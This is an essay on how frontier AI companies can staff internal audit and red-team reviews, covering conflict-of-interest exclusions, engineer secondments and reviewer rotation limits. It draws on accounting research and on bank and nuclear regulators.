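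Different kinds of work also age at different speeds. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue that conclusions about a model's behaviour go out of date quickly as attackers find new methods. They say logging, access controls and monitoring change more slowly, and the rules on who can approve a release more slowly still. These are judgements, not measurements, but they fit how developers work. The results of a red-team exercise in January may hardly matter by September, whereas an access control designed in January could still be in use three years later.

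A company could instead end the exclusion when it replaces the person's work. Suppose it installs a new classifier in November, with a threshold that somebody else has chosen. None of the engineer's work remains, but a 12-month rule that runs from her move to audit would stop her from reviewing the classifier until the following April. If the company keeps the old classifier until the summer, the same rule would let her review her own threshold in May. The Institute's wording allows a company to prevent this, because only the presumption expires, while the basic duty not to assess one's former activities has no end date. But a busy manager may well treat the end of month 12 as permission for her to start.

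A rule that lets an employee review a system once her work on it has been replaced also has problems. Engineers may rewrite a classifier's code but keep its threshold of 70, or train a new classifier on requests labelled by the old one, so that it repeats the old mistakes. The company should treat her work as replaced only when someone else has made the decision again using new evidence. Even then, she might want the replacement to look worse than what she built, and her friends may still run it.

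The safest rule is to exclude a reviewer from any review that touches her own work until 12 months have passed and the company has replaced that work. Replacing a widely used evaluation tool could take years, and the company would need more reviewers in the meantime. It would need fewer if it excluded people only for work that took judgement, and only from the part of a review that touches that work.

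### From declaration to exception

When a new reviewer starts, she should list every team she has belonged to since joining the company, and all the code, data, tests and decisions in which she had a real say. The Institute suggests written forms on which auditors disclose possible conflicts or confirm that they know of none. Because people forget, internal audit should compare her list with the company's code history, which shows who changed each file. The code history won't show choices people made in meetings, so the auditors should also ask a few of her former colleagues.

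Internal audit then keeps a register of past work. In September, the engineer's entries might look like this:

| Past work | Her part | Still in use? | When the exclusion ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier threshold | Chose the setting of 70 | Yes, in the new model | When someone else sets it again from new evidence, but not before next April |
| Classifier training data | Selected a third of the examples | Yes, in the new model | When engineers retrain the classifier without relying on her selection, but not before next April |
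| Prompts for testing the classifier | Wrote 200 of them | No, retired in June | Next April |
| Shared logging tool | Renamed a field | Yes, in every model | No exclusion, because the work was routine |

Before each review, the planner compares the register with a list of everything the model uses, including shared filters and any older model that answers some of its requests. Engineers will normally supply that list, and the auditors should check it against the running system. If the list leaves out the classifier, comparing it with the register won't reveal the conflict. The planner should also ask each reviewer about conflicts again, as the Institute recommends, because a reviewer may remember a decision only when she sees what the review covers.

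If the comparison reveals a conflict, the reviewer recuses herself from judging that work. The engineer would not choose the tests for the classifier, read drafts about it, rate the seriousness of any flaw or supervise the colleague who does these things. That colleague should also write the report's overall conclusion, since the safety of the whole model may depend on the classifier. The engineer can still answer questions as a witness, with her answers kept on file. The auditors can then learn from her that she chose 70 to avoid blocking biology students, and someone else decides whether that was a good reason.

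Sometimes nobody else on the team can do the audit. The Institute suggests reassigning the reviewer, postponing the audit, changing its scope, or paying an outsider to perform or supervise it. Postponing achieves little if the launch goes ahead anyway. Narrowing the scope could leave the most important filter unexamined, and the report to the board would have to disclose the gap. An outsider would need access to confidential systems, which takes time to arrange.

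A second reader is a quicker option. The accountants' code accepts this safeguard for some conflicts, provided that the person checking the audit is suitable and was not involved in the earlier work. At an AI company, the second reader should see the raw results and reach a conclusion before reading the first reviewer's, because otherwise they may simply agree with it. For public interest entities, which include listed companies, the code bans audit firms from keeping the books of companies they audit, even with a second reader. By the same reasoning, a second reader may be enough when the conflict concerns a minor monitoring tool, but a filter against dangerous pathogens needs a different reviewer.

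Someone must also have the power to grant exceptions. Under the Institute's standards, an auditor reports a conflict to the chief audit executive or a supervisor. If the chief audit executive finds that the conflict affects the auditor's work, he discusses it with the managers under review, senior management or the board, and decides what to do. He must disclose any conflict of his own to the board. If he is also responsible for another part of the company, an independent person outside internal audit must oversee any assurance work on that part.

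An AI company should also require that every exception be in writing, cover a single review and go to the board committee with the reviewer's findings. For a red team, the chief audit executive or the committee could decide whether to grant an exception, but anyone responsible for the launch date never should. The managers under review may give their opinion but should have no veto, because they have a motive to call a former engineer biased if she knows the weaknesses in their filter.

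Some conflicts will be discovered only after the review is finished. If a colleague realises in October that the September reviewer had set the classifier's threshold herself, the chief audit executive must tell the people who relied on the report. Another auditor should then repeat the review, even if the model is already on sale.

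## Setting up a fixed-term secondment

A company could avoid most of these conflicts by hiring reviewers who have never worked on its models, but such people are scarce and need time to learn how the company's systems fit together. It can also second its own engineers to the reviewing team for a fixed term, after which they return to ordinary work, normally in the team they came from (their home team). Seconded engineers bring recent knowledge of how the company builds its safeguards. But throughout the posting they know that they will soon depend again on people they might have to criticise.

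Other industries have long used temporary reviewers. The American nuclear industry staffs part of its own safety body with people on loan from power companies, and accounting researchers have studied how the prospect of the next job affects internal auditors.

### Companies that use internal audit to train managers

Many large companies staff internal audit partly with people who will soon leave it for management. Researchers call such a team a management training ground. *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function as a Management Training Ground* (Messier, Reynolds and colleagues, 2011) reports that over half of all companies with internal auditors do this. However, the dissertation *Can Using the Internal Audit Function as a Training Ground for Management* (Eller, 2014) cites one survey that found 23% and another, of Fortune 1000 companies, that found 65%. Some companies recruit people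 into audit with the promise of a management job later. Others move an operations manager into audit for three to five years and then back to a higher post, which is closer to a secondment.

Companies benefit from secondments because future managers see how several departments work, and executives see how those managers perform. The prospect of a management job also makes audit more attractive to experienced candidates, as Burton, Starliper and colleagues (2015) found in *The Effects of Using the Internal Audit Function as a Management Training Ground*.

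Managers may also take temporary auditors more seriously. For *The Value to Management of Using the Internal Audit Function*, Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues (2018) surveyed 355 chief audit executives. The executives thought senior managers were more likely to act on recommendations from auditors who were due to move into management. Two experiments, with 147 executives and 47 workers recruited online, gave the same result. Managers preferred these auditors' recommendations mainly because they credited them with more natural ability. At an AI company, engineers might likewise fix a flaw sooner if a colleague they admire reports it. This would work only if the company seconded people whom engineers admire.

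General Electric long used a multi-year rotation through its audit staff to prepare future leaders. According to *Is GE's Rotational Audit Announcement Good News or Bad?* (Chambers, 2020), the company decided to end the programme in 2020 to streamline its operations. We can infer little from that reason about whether the rotation made GE's audits better or worse.

Other research has found drawbacks to rotation. Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015), in *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality*, interviewed 11 chief audit executives and two chairs of audit committees, the board committees that oversee a company's accounts and auditors. They then tested what they heard against company records. Companies that rotated their internal auditors had significantly lower financial reporting quality, a measure of how far readers can trust the accounts. Companies choose whether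 to rotate auditors, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

Controls that reduced the problem included consistent leadership or supervision of the audit team, oversight by the audit committee, and oversight and direction by management. An AI company can copy the first two. Direction by management is riskier for safety reviewers, since the pressure often comes from managers who want to launch a model.

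External auditors, the outside firms that check a company's accounts, charge more when the company uses internal audit as a training ground. Messier and colleagues ran an experiment to learn why and found that external auditors considered the internal auditors in such teams less objective but no less competent. The firms were presumably charging for work they would otherwise have trusted the company's own staff to do. An outside evaluator of AI models might likewise repeat tests that seconded engineers had already run.

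### How the next job affects an auditor's judgement

Experiments can test objectivity more directly. Rose, Rose and Norman (2013), in *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised when the internal audit function*, gave 74 internal auditors a case in which management wanted to record revenue aggressively. Those who expected to move into senior management were more likely to take management's side. The researchers also varied the board's control over these promotions, and auditors were even less objective when the board had more control. This result is surprising, and one small experiment isn't conclusive, but a company shouldn't assume that giving promotion decisions to directors will remove the pressure.

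Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground and reporting lines*, tested 79 experienced internal auditors from the gaming industry. The auditors rated the risks of a major investment in a case where management and the audit committee disagreed about it, and recommended what to do. When internal audit was not a management training ground, risk ratings did not differ significantly between auditors who reported to management and those who reported to the committee. When it was, auditors who reported to management gave ratings closer to what management wanted.

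Reporting to the committee was less helpful for the final recommendation. Training-ground auditors leaned towards management's preference, and auditors unexpectedly made more favourable recommendations to the committee than to management. An AI company should therefore assign a review's overall conclusion to someone who will not return to engineering, even if the whole team reports to the board.

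Eller quotes a dilemma from Richard Chambers, then head of the Institute of Internal Auditors. An auditor who will rotate into another unit in a year has just found serious problems in the one where she most wants to work, and must decide whether to report them. In Eller's experiment, internal auditors considered a fraud worth either 1% or 30% of a company's net income. Auditors whom the company was grooming for management were less likely to report the fraud to their superior, whatever its size. They still believed they had a duty to report it, and they did not expect to suffer more for reporting it than other auditors did, but they felt less urgency. They treated the large fraud as no more urgent than the small one. This could matter a great deal in an AI company, where a finding reported a week after launch may come too late to prevent harm.

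However, one experiment found no significant difference in caution between career internal auditors and those in training for management. In *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, Chacko (2020) asked experienced internal auditors in the United States and India to assess the risks of fraud and weak controls, expecting the career auditors to be more cautious. The result does not prove that the two groups judge alike, but it suggests that the effect may depend on the task or on how clearly management has stated what it wants.

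The effect found in the accounting results probably has the same direction in AI safety, because a seconded engineer also expects to work for people whose choices she is judging. Its size is harder to predict, because the experiments used written cases in which no real job was at stake. The auditors also expected promotion into senior management, while a seconded engineer may expect only her old job back. But she will return to the particular people she criticised, whereas an auditor in training may end up in a different part of the company.

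Accountants can also check an auditor's judgement against detailed rules. A safety reviewer may have to decide without an agreed standard whether a filter that stops 97% of attacks is good enough, which makes it easier to settle on a convenient answer. But a red-teamer who breaks the filter can show her colleagues the attack and let them repeat it. The prospect of returning after the secondment is therefore likely to do most harm when she has to interpret an unclear result or decide whether to keep testing.

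### Loaned staff in the nuclear industry

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, is the American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body. Power companies founded it in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. It evaluates their plants against standards that often exceed legal requirements, while a government regulator inspects the plants separately.

INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes a staff of about 360, of whom about 300 were permanent and the rest on loan. The loans typically lasted 18 to 24 months, and people on loan made up about a third of the technical staff. Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, gives similar numbers, with 300 staff and about 60 people on loan.

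The power companies whose plants INPO evaluates lend it staff, and INPO expects every member company to take part. Companies abroad also send liaison engineers. One from Taipower, Taiwan's power company, took part in plant evaluations, peer reviews, the accreditation of training programmes and visits to help plants with particular needs. The engineer also carried out tasks for Taipower and collected information for its nuclear units. Working for both organisations suits an exchange of expertise between companies, but it would be a serious conflict of interest for someone reviewing their own employer's safeguards.

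INPO also uses much shorter loans. In 2006 the industry lent it more than 600 people for short assignments, especially on the teams that visit plants to evaluate them or accredit their training. INPO also lends a few of its permanent employees to the industry. Jeff Place, its executive vice president for industry strategy, once worked on loan as a vice president at the power company Xcel Energy.

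American nuclear plants improved greatly after INPO was created. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have at full power, and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Radiation doses and industrial accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels. These are INPO's own figures, and they do not separate the effect of loaned staff from the effects of permanent evaluators, better equipment or government regulation. The industry also had failures in those years, including severe damage to a reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant. INPO, which issued a report on the damage in 2002, calls it a defining moment that showed what can happen when safety culture gets too little attention.

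INPO's experience therefore shows that a safety body can run for decades with borrowed experts, but not how much they improve its judgement. INPO also has advantages over a secondment within one company. It had 27 members in 2007, so most of the plants a loaned engineer might visit belonged to someone other than her employer. Its members also all have reason to want honest evaluations, because an accident at one plant hurts them all. At an AI company, however, the lead of a safeguards team may gain more from a quick approval than from a strict review.

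### Which posts suit seconded engineers

At INPO, permanent staff outnumber loaned staff by about five to one, and an AI company should also keep a permanent core. Seconded engineers are most useful where career auditors lack technical knowledge. Gomez and colleagues say that auditing a model's behaviour requires scarce AI safety specialists, but people with ordinary IT and security audit skills can examine much of the surrounding system, such as access controls and logs. Auditing how the company makes decisions relies mainly on interviews and documents.

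A company should place most of its seconded engineers on model tests and a few on the surrounding systems. Career auditors should examine how executives decide to release a model, because a research engineer who will return to her old job in eight months would find it hard to report that the head of research ignored the company's safety policy.

The head of the reviewing team should also hold a permanent post. Some companies rotate their chief audit executives, and FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* describes the risk when a finance manager who has worked for the chief financial officer takes the job and may work for that person again. The Institute of Internal Auditors recommends that the audit committee help select and evaluate a rotating chief and look closely at how the team audits the area the chief came from and expects to rejoin. The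 chief should also report to someone outside that area if possible. A permanent head makes most of these precautions unnecessary and provides the consistent leadership that Christ and colleagues found helpful.

Career staff should also check whether engineers have fixed the flaws found in earlier reviews, because fixes can take longer than a secondment. They should also receive employees' confidential reports, because an engineer who has seen a colleague hide a test result is unlikely to tell a reviewer who will work beside that colleague again after the secondment.

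A career auditor should lead every review. Suppose a seconded engineer tests another team's biology filter by attacking it. She designs and runs the attacks and records the results. The career auditor checks that she followed the plan, discusses with her how serious each flaw is, and writes the overall conclusion. If they disagree, the report should include both opinions, so that the auditor can't quietly tone down what the engineer found.

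### Why the home team should not choose

Asking the lead of the safeguards team to send somebody would be the quickest way to fill a post, but the lead has at least two bad reasons for choosing a particular person. The lead does know everyone's skills and can judge who will be free. With a launch approaching, though, the lead will want to keep the best engineers and send someone the team can spare. A lead who worries about the reviewers may prefer a loyal engineer who will defend the team's methods and pass on news of forthcoming tests.

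A lead could also use a secondment to get rid of a critic. An engineer who keeps objecting to the filter's test results might be a very good reviewer, but if the lead sends her away against her will, the rest of the team will learn that people who object get removed. Even a well-meant nomination is a problem, because the engineer starts her posting owing a favor to a manager she is supposed to be independent of.

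The head of the reviewing team should advertise the post and choose among volunteers. Applicants can name colleagues who know their work, including at least one from outside their home team. The head can ask the home team's lead for factual information about an applicant's skills and current projects. The lead may ask once to delay the start by up to two months, but should not be able to refuse the posting or offer someone else. To ease the burden on the home team, the company should pay for a replacement while the engineer is away.

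Choosing among volunteers has its own bias, because people who volunteer may already be sceptical of the company's safeguards or may want a break from deadlines. The head can deal with this by giving each finalist a small exercise, such as an ambiguous test log from a retired model, and asking what she would conclude and what further evidence she would want. The answers can help the head avoid choosing someone who declares every model dangerous or explains every failure away.

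### How long the term should run

A new reviewer takes time to become useful. If a seconded engineer needs three months to learn the work and one month at the end to hand it over, the share of a *T*-month term left for full work is (*T* − 4) ÷ *T*. A six-month secondment leaves two months, or 33% of the term. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a rapid, limited audit takes six to eight weeks, so the engineer would have time for only one.

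In a longer posting, learning the job takes up a smaller share of the time, but the engineer's knowledge of current methods becomes more dated. At the pace of Anthropic's releases in the summer of 2026, an engineer who left for two years would miss working on about 20 models. The last two columns of the table show the estimated effect if each month away takes two or four percentage points off the value of her work. With a loss of two points, a month's work at the end of the first year is worth 76% of what it would have been at the start. Each figure is the total value of her work as a share of what a fully trained and up-to-date reviewer could have done over the whole term.

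| Term | Months of full work | Productive share | Rapid audits, one at a time | Value with a loss of 2 points a month | Value with a loss of 4 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 33% | 1 | 31% | 28% |
| 12 months | 8 | 67% | 4–5 | 57% | 48% |
| 18 months | 14 | 78% | 7–10 | 62% | 47% |
| 24 months | 20 | 83% | 10–14 | 62% | 40% |

The loss rates are assumptions, and a company would have to estimate them from experience. But six months is a poor choice at either rate. If knowledge goes out of date slowly, the value levels off between 18 and 24 months, so the last six months keep her away from engineering for no gain. If it goes out of date quickly, the best term is a little over a year. INPO's loans of 18 to 24 months fit the slower rate, which makes sense because power plants change little from year to year.

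The company should therefore set the term individually for each person. A researcher who trains models and will spend her posting reading other people's test results should probably stay for 12 months, because she will get little practice in her own field. An engineer who will spend the posting building new attacks on models could stay for 18 months, because the work keeps her skills current. A security engineer who reviews access controls could stay for 24 months, because those controls change more slowly. Someone who returns for a second posting may need only one month of learning. She would then have ten productive months in a 12-month term, or 83%, the same share as a newcomer who stays for two years.

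If a look-back period bars an engineer from reviewing her own past work for at least a year after she leaves her team, it covers the whole of a 12-month secondment. Reviewers can then draw on her knowledge of that work only by questioning her as a witness. This is not a reason to lengthen the secondment, because she should not review her home team at any point during it, and by the time the exclusion ends she may be only months away from rejoining that team.

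Both sides should agree on the end date before the secondee starts. If her manager could keep extending the posting, she would have a reason to please that manager, much as the chance of reappointment gives members of OpenAI's advisory group a reason to please the company's leadership. A short extension to finish a review is reasonable, but the head of the reviewing team should decide on it and tell the board committee why.

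### Training before the first review

Seconded engineers and outside recruits need different training. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Talent Management* points out that outside recruits bring a fresh perspective but need longer to learn the company's procedures and culture. A seconded engineer already knows these, but she has probably never had to decide how much evidence is enough to support a conclusion, or to write a finding that directors without technical training can use.

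The secondee can spend her first month learning how to plan a review, choose samples and keep records that let another person check her work. She should also fill in the register of her past work and practise on a completed review. If she misses a flaw that the original reviewers found, she learns about her own habits without putting anyone at risk.

In the second month she follows a career auditor through a live review. She attends the interviews and drafts some of the findings, but does not rate their severity. In the third month she runs part of a review herself, and a second reviewer independently examines the raw results. Formal audits often take several weeks, so three months should let her see at least one from initial plan to final report.

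The training should also prepare the engineer for pressure from friends. The career auditor could play a former teammate who asks over lunch whether the filter will pass. Refusing is easier after some practice, and the engineer can also learn what she is allowed to tell friends, such as the date their lead will receive the draft report.

During the last month she starts no new reviews. She lists her unfinished work, explains her test code to her successor, and notes any doubts that were left out of her reports. Her successor should be able to repeat her most important test before she leaves.

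### The written agreement

The engineer, the head of the reviewing team and the lead of her home team should all sign an agreement before the posting begins, and the board committee should receive a copy. For an 18-month secondment to internal audit, its main terms could be as follows:

| Subject | What the three people agree |
|---|---|
| Dates | The posting runs from 1 February to 31 July of the following year. The chief audit executive may extend it once, by up to two months, so that the engineer can finish a review. |
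| Management and pay | Internal audit manages the engineer, assesses her work and pays her. No part of her pay depends on a model's release date. |
| Excluded work | She does not review her home team at any time during the posting. She also stays out of any other review that touches her past work until the exclusion in the register ends. |
| Contact with the home team | She does no work for her home team and takes no instructions from its lead. Questions about her old code go through the chief audit executive. |
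| Early return | The home team cannot recall her. She may leave by choice, and the chief audit executive may end the posting for poor work or misconduct after informing the board committee. |
| Confidential material | She loses access to audit files when she returns. Auditors replace any secret test prompts she has seen before they next test her team's models. |
| The job afterwards | The agreement names the post and level to which she will return, and the person outside her home team who will deal with any complaint about her treatment. |

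The rule on secret prompts adds work, because good prompts take time to write. But the engineer can't forget the prompts she has seen, and even if she tries not to use them, she may build a filter that happens to block exactly those requests. The next test would then make the filter look safer than it is. If replacing every prompt is too much work, auditors can keep one set that no seconded engineer ever sees.

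The ban on early recall will matter most when a launch is in trouble. Suppose the safeguards team discovers that its filter fails on requests in Portuguese, and the engineer who knows that part of the code is on secondment to internal audit. Her old lead asks for two weeks of her time. Under the agreement, she can answer written questions about how the code works, and the chief audit executive keeps a record of the answers. She cannot go back to repair the filter, because she would then be responsible for part of a safeguard that her colleagues in internal audit may have to review a month later.

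## Limiting how long a reviewer stays with one unit

Seconded engineers go back to their home teams within about two years, but career auditors and red-teamers could review the same safeguards team for a decade unless the company limits how long they stay with one unit. A reviewer who reaches the limit normally keeps her job and moves to a different unit, so the company loses some of her knowledge of one team but keeps her skill as a reviewer.

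Reviewers get better at finding problems the longer they stay with a unit. An auditor who reviews a biology filter for the first time has to ask the engineers which logs exist and which past failures were serious. By her third year, she knows that the nightly tests skip requests in other languages and that the engineers never made a repair they promised last spring. But by then she has also worked through several difficult launches with them, and she may accept a weak explanation because their explanations have usually been right. She may also hesitate to criticise a part of the filter that she approved two years earlier, because the finding would expose her own mistake.

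An invented example shows how a company could weigh these effects. Suppose a reviewer finds half of the serious flaws in a unit's work in her first year and 86% in her fifth, but plays down more of what she finds as she grows closer to the engineers. The table compares a unit where this happens slowly with one where it happens quickly, perhaps because reviewers and engineers share an office. The two "average" columns give the share of all serious flaws that she both finds and reports in full, averaged over every year up to that point.

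| Year with the unit | Flaws she finds | Share reported in full (slow case) | Average so far (slow case) | Share reported in full (quick case) | Average so far (quick case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 98% | 49% | 95% | 48% |
| 2 | 70% | 95% | 58% | 85% | 54% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 63% | 73% | 55% |
| 4 | 84% | 83% | 64% | 60% | 54% |
| 5 | 86% | 75% | 64% | 50% | 52% |

In the slow case, the reviewer does her best work in the third year, when she finds and reports 72% of the flaws. Moving her then would be a mistake, because her successor would find and report only 49% in the first year. The company should keep her as long as her next year would beat her average so far, which here means four or five years. In the quick case, she would find and report 50% of the flaws in her fourth year, below her average of 55% over the first three, so she should move after the third year.

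### Current limits for examiners, inspectors and audit partners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States and stations examiners full time at the largest ones. An examiner-in-charge leads the team at each bank, and the OCC periodically moves these leaders to other banks. *Large Bank Supervision* (2018), the OCC's handbook for its examiners, lists objectivity, cross-training and growth in expertise as the reasons. The last two concern skill, since an examiner who has worked at several banks can compare a weak control with more examples.

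After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, some critics argued that the OCC's resident examiners had become too close to bank managers to notice unsafe behaviour. American Banker reported in 2014 that the OCC would reduce the number of resident examiners and rotate the rest between institutions on a five-year schedule.

The Federal Reserve's regional banks also rotate the managers of their supervisory teams every five years, so that staff with "fresh eyes" look at each firm. *Large Bank Supervision* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes this rule. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that examiners who deal with bank officials frequently may form relationships that compromise their objectivity. The Federal Reserve also brings outsiders into a bank without removing the people who know it, by running "horizontal" examinations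 in which staff from across the system compare one subject at several banks.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the partner who leads a listed company's audit and the partner who reviews it may serve for no more than five consecutive years. Securities and Exchange Commission rules then keep both away from that company's audit for five years. Without this break, an audit firm could replace the partners for a few months and then bring them back. The company may keep the same audit firm, so new partners can learn from the firm's files and junior staff. Very small audit firms are exempt if the audit regulator reviews the affected audits at least every three years.

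The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* makes managers partly responsible for their inspectors' objectivity and requires them to stay involved in the work on site. An earlier version of the policy (NRC, 2005) limited resident inspectors to seven years at a site. It did not limit the number of sites or total years they could serve as residents, provided they performed acceptably. They could leave a site early for a promotion or another assignment.

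In 2026 the NRC lengthened the maximum stay for resident inspectors at fuel-cycle plants, such as those that make reactor fuel, from seven years to ten and added guidance on objectivity. The revised rules require these inspectors to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site (NRC, 2026). That is little time away during a ten-year stay, but it lets an inspector see whether something she has come to regard as normal would surprise her elsewhere.

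| Reviewer | Longest stay | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| OCC examiner-in-charge at a large bank | 5 years | The same job at a different bank |
| OCC team lead at a large bank | 10 years in one position | Another position, which can be at the same bank |
| Federal Reserve manager of a supervisory team | 5 years | A different assignment |
| Lead or reviewing partner on a listed company's audit | 5 years | Five years away from that company's audit |
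| NRC resident inspector at a reactor (2005 policy) | 7 years | Another site, with no limit on total service |
| NRC resident inspector at a fuel-cycle plant (2026 policy) | 10 years | Another assignment |

The nuclear limits are longer than the banking limits, perhaps because a resident inspector has to learn one particular plant and usually has to move house to take a new post. The NRC also monitors how well it recruits and keeps resident inspectors (*Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment*, 2024), and shorter stays would make both harder. A reviewer at an AI company can usually change units without moving house, so the company has less reason to accept a limit as long as ten years.

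### Gaps in the bank regulators' rotation

A regulator can follow a rotation rule and still leave people in place for a long time. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) found that the OCC counted a change of subject as a rotation for team leads. A team lead could oversee credit risk at a bank for ten years and then asset management there for another ten. The deputy comptrollers above them, who each managed a group of large banks, had no limit. They had served about three and a half years on average, so this exemption may have done little harm.

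The OCC's limits applied to managers who made day-to-day supervisory decisions, who were 23.2% of the large-bank staff in August 2018. A union agreement excluded the other employees. OCC officials were interested in including them but had set no date. One argument for moving only the managers is that they have the most influence over findings, while their staff preserve the team's knowledge of the bank. However, a new manager depends on those staff to learn about the bank, and if they have become too friendly with it, their account will probably be too favorable.

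The OCC then treated rotation as evidence that it had capture under control. When its risk office assessed the danger of capture, it looked at the tone of press coverage and whether examiners had rotated on time. It did not analyse how many employees were moving to and from banks, although the ethics office collected some of that information. The OCC could not tell from rotation records whether examiners were lenient, because an examiner can be lenient in her first year at a bank as well as in her fifth.

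GAO also found gaps in the records that a new examiner would inherit. In two of the three examinations whose files it studied, examiners had proposed formal demands that the bank fix a problem, but the final letter omitted them and the files did not explain why. OCC policy required staff to delete earlier drafts, and in one case only the ninth and final version of the letter remained. A new examiner could not learn from such files what her predecessor had dropped, or whether there had been a good reason.

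The OCC replied that deleting drafts kept unnecessary material out of its records, though it had found no added cost or storage problem from keeping the drafts. It agreed with one of GAO's nine recommendations, disagreed with five and took no position on three.

GAO's 2017 criticism of the Federal Reserve concerned its supervision programme as a whole, not rotation in particular. The four regional banks that supervised the largest firms lacked common guidance on how to carry out the programme's policies, and nobody regularly checked whether they were doing so. Practice also varied by manager. Some encouraged open discussion, while others required little documentation and forbade staff to meet bank officials unless the manager was present. Rotating managers every five years eventually removes a bad manager from a team, but it also removes good ones. A regulator therefore needs rules on meetings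 and records that stay the same when the manager changes.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) limited the examiners in charge of large banks to five years but set no limit for case managers, who coordinate communications with a bank and review the examiners' reports. In *Bank Supervision* (2024), GAO recommended that the FDIC consider rotating the case managers who handle large banks. Examiners at two of four selected banks had told GAO that managers changed or deleted important findings without asking them. One examiner-in-charge learned that findings had been removed only after seeing the final report on its way to the bank.

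The FDIC disagreed with GAO's recommendation, arguing that case managers work in regional offices, visit banks only occasionally, and themselves guard against capture in the examination teams. It also complained that some of GAO's findings seemed to rest only on interviews with individual examiners. GAO accepted that a rule for every case manager could be onerous, since most FDIC banks are small, and narrowed its proposal to the largest and most complex banks. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports that GAO repeated the proposal in a letter to the FDIC's chair in 2026.

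An AI company should decide whose time with a unit to limit by asking who can change a finding. A senior auditor who never visits the safeguards team but edits every report about it needs a limit more than the tester who runs the attacks does. The head of the reviewing team can't be rotated to another unit, because she oversees reviews of all of them. The board committee could instead pay an outside firm to re-examine a sample of the findings she has softened or removed.

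### What experiments and field studies have found

Klaus Abbink tested rotation in a laboratory in *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004). Participants playing firms could offer money to participants playing public officials, who could then make a decision that helped the firm but harmed others. Abbink paired firms and officials at random each round, and both the size of the bribes and the number of harmful decisions were significantly lower than in an earlier experiment that kept the same pairs throughout. A firm and an official could not count on meeting again, so a favour was less likely to be returned.

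Few AI reviewers are likely to take bribes, but they do exchange favours with engineers. A team lead might hand over logs quickly because the reviewer was understanding about the last launch. Rotation weakens such arrangements. However, the officials in Abbink's experiment had nothing to learn about the firms, so they lost no expertise when they changed partners. The experiment isolates the benefit of rotation, so a company cannot work out from it how often to rotate reviewers.

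Factory audits provide evidence on the loss of rigour at real sites. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when a member of the team had audited the factory before. They also reported fewer when the team had less experience or training. A company should therefore want experienced reviewers who are new to the unit, which it can get by moving reviewers between units instead of replacing them with beginners.

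A falling number of reported violations could also mean that a factory has improved since the auditor's last visit. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) partly avoids this problem by comparing the results of US Food and Drug Administration inspections with later product recalls. When the same investigator kept returning to a plant, the inspection results became worse at predicting recalls. If the plants had simply improved, good results should still have predicted fewer recalls.

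Neither field study was an experiment, and managers may send particular inspectors back to particular sites for reasons that also affect the results. A reviewer in an AI company sees the engineers far more often than a factory auditor sees a supplier, so she could grow close to them sooner, but she also has more opportunities to learn.

*Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) uses Chinese data on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. Outsiders rarely see these corrections, so the data gave an unusually direct view of the auditors' work. Adjustments were significantly more frequent in the departing partner's last year before a mandatory rotation and in the new partner's first year after it.

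The rise in the first year is consistent with a new partner seeing things the previous one missed. The rise in the last year suggests that partners become stricter when they know a successor is about to see their work. If so, some of the benefit of a limit comes before the reviewer moves, but only if she knows the date well in advance and her successor will look closely at the work she leaves. The OCC's deleted drafts would have weakened this incentive.

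Other accounting research has found that new audit partners do worse. Litt, Sharma and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality*, found that the quality of the accounts was lower in the first two years under a new partner than in the last two under the old one. They took this as a sign of lost knowledge about the client. In Taiwan, Chen, Lin and Lin (2008) found that managers used less discretion to shape reported profits the longer a partner had served. Christ and colleagues' study of rotating internal auditors supports the same conclusion.

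These results conflict less than they seem to. Audit adjustments record only the problems that auditors noticed, but the quality of the published accounts also depends on the ones they missed. A new audit partner may correct more of the visible errors but miss one that only someone with years of experience at the company would recognise. Likewise, a newcomer to an AI safeguards team might question a pass mark that everybody else had stopped thinking about, but overlook a gap between two filters because nobody told her they were once a single system. This is a good reason to change reviewers one at a time.

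### A staggered schedule for four reviewers

Suppose four career reviewers cover a company's safeguards team, each with a limit of four years. If they start one year apart, one leaves and is replaced every year. Right after a replacement, the four have spent zero, one, two and three years with the team, an average of 1.5 years. That average rises to 2.5 years just before the next replacement, so the long-run average is two years.

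If all four reviewers start on the same day, their average time with the unit over the whole period is also two years, but they all leave together. For several months afterwards, nobody on the review team knows the safeguards well enough to challenge the engineers' account of them.

| Schedule | Who leaves | Average familiarity just after a change | Average familiarity just before the next change |
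|---|---|---|---|
| Four start one year apart | One person every year | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Two pairs start two years apart | Two people every two years | 1 year | 3 years |
| All four start together | Four people every four years | None | 4 years |

If *N* reviewers have a limit of *L* years and start at equal intervals, their average familiarity ranges from *L*/2 − *L*/(2*N*) to *L*/2 + *L*/(2*N*). Adding reviewers makes the team's knowledge steadier without changing its average. A longer limit raises the average but gives each person more time to grow close to the engineers.

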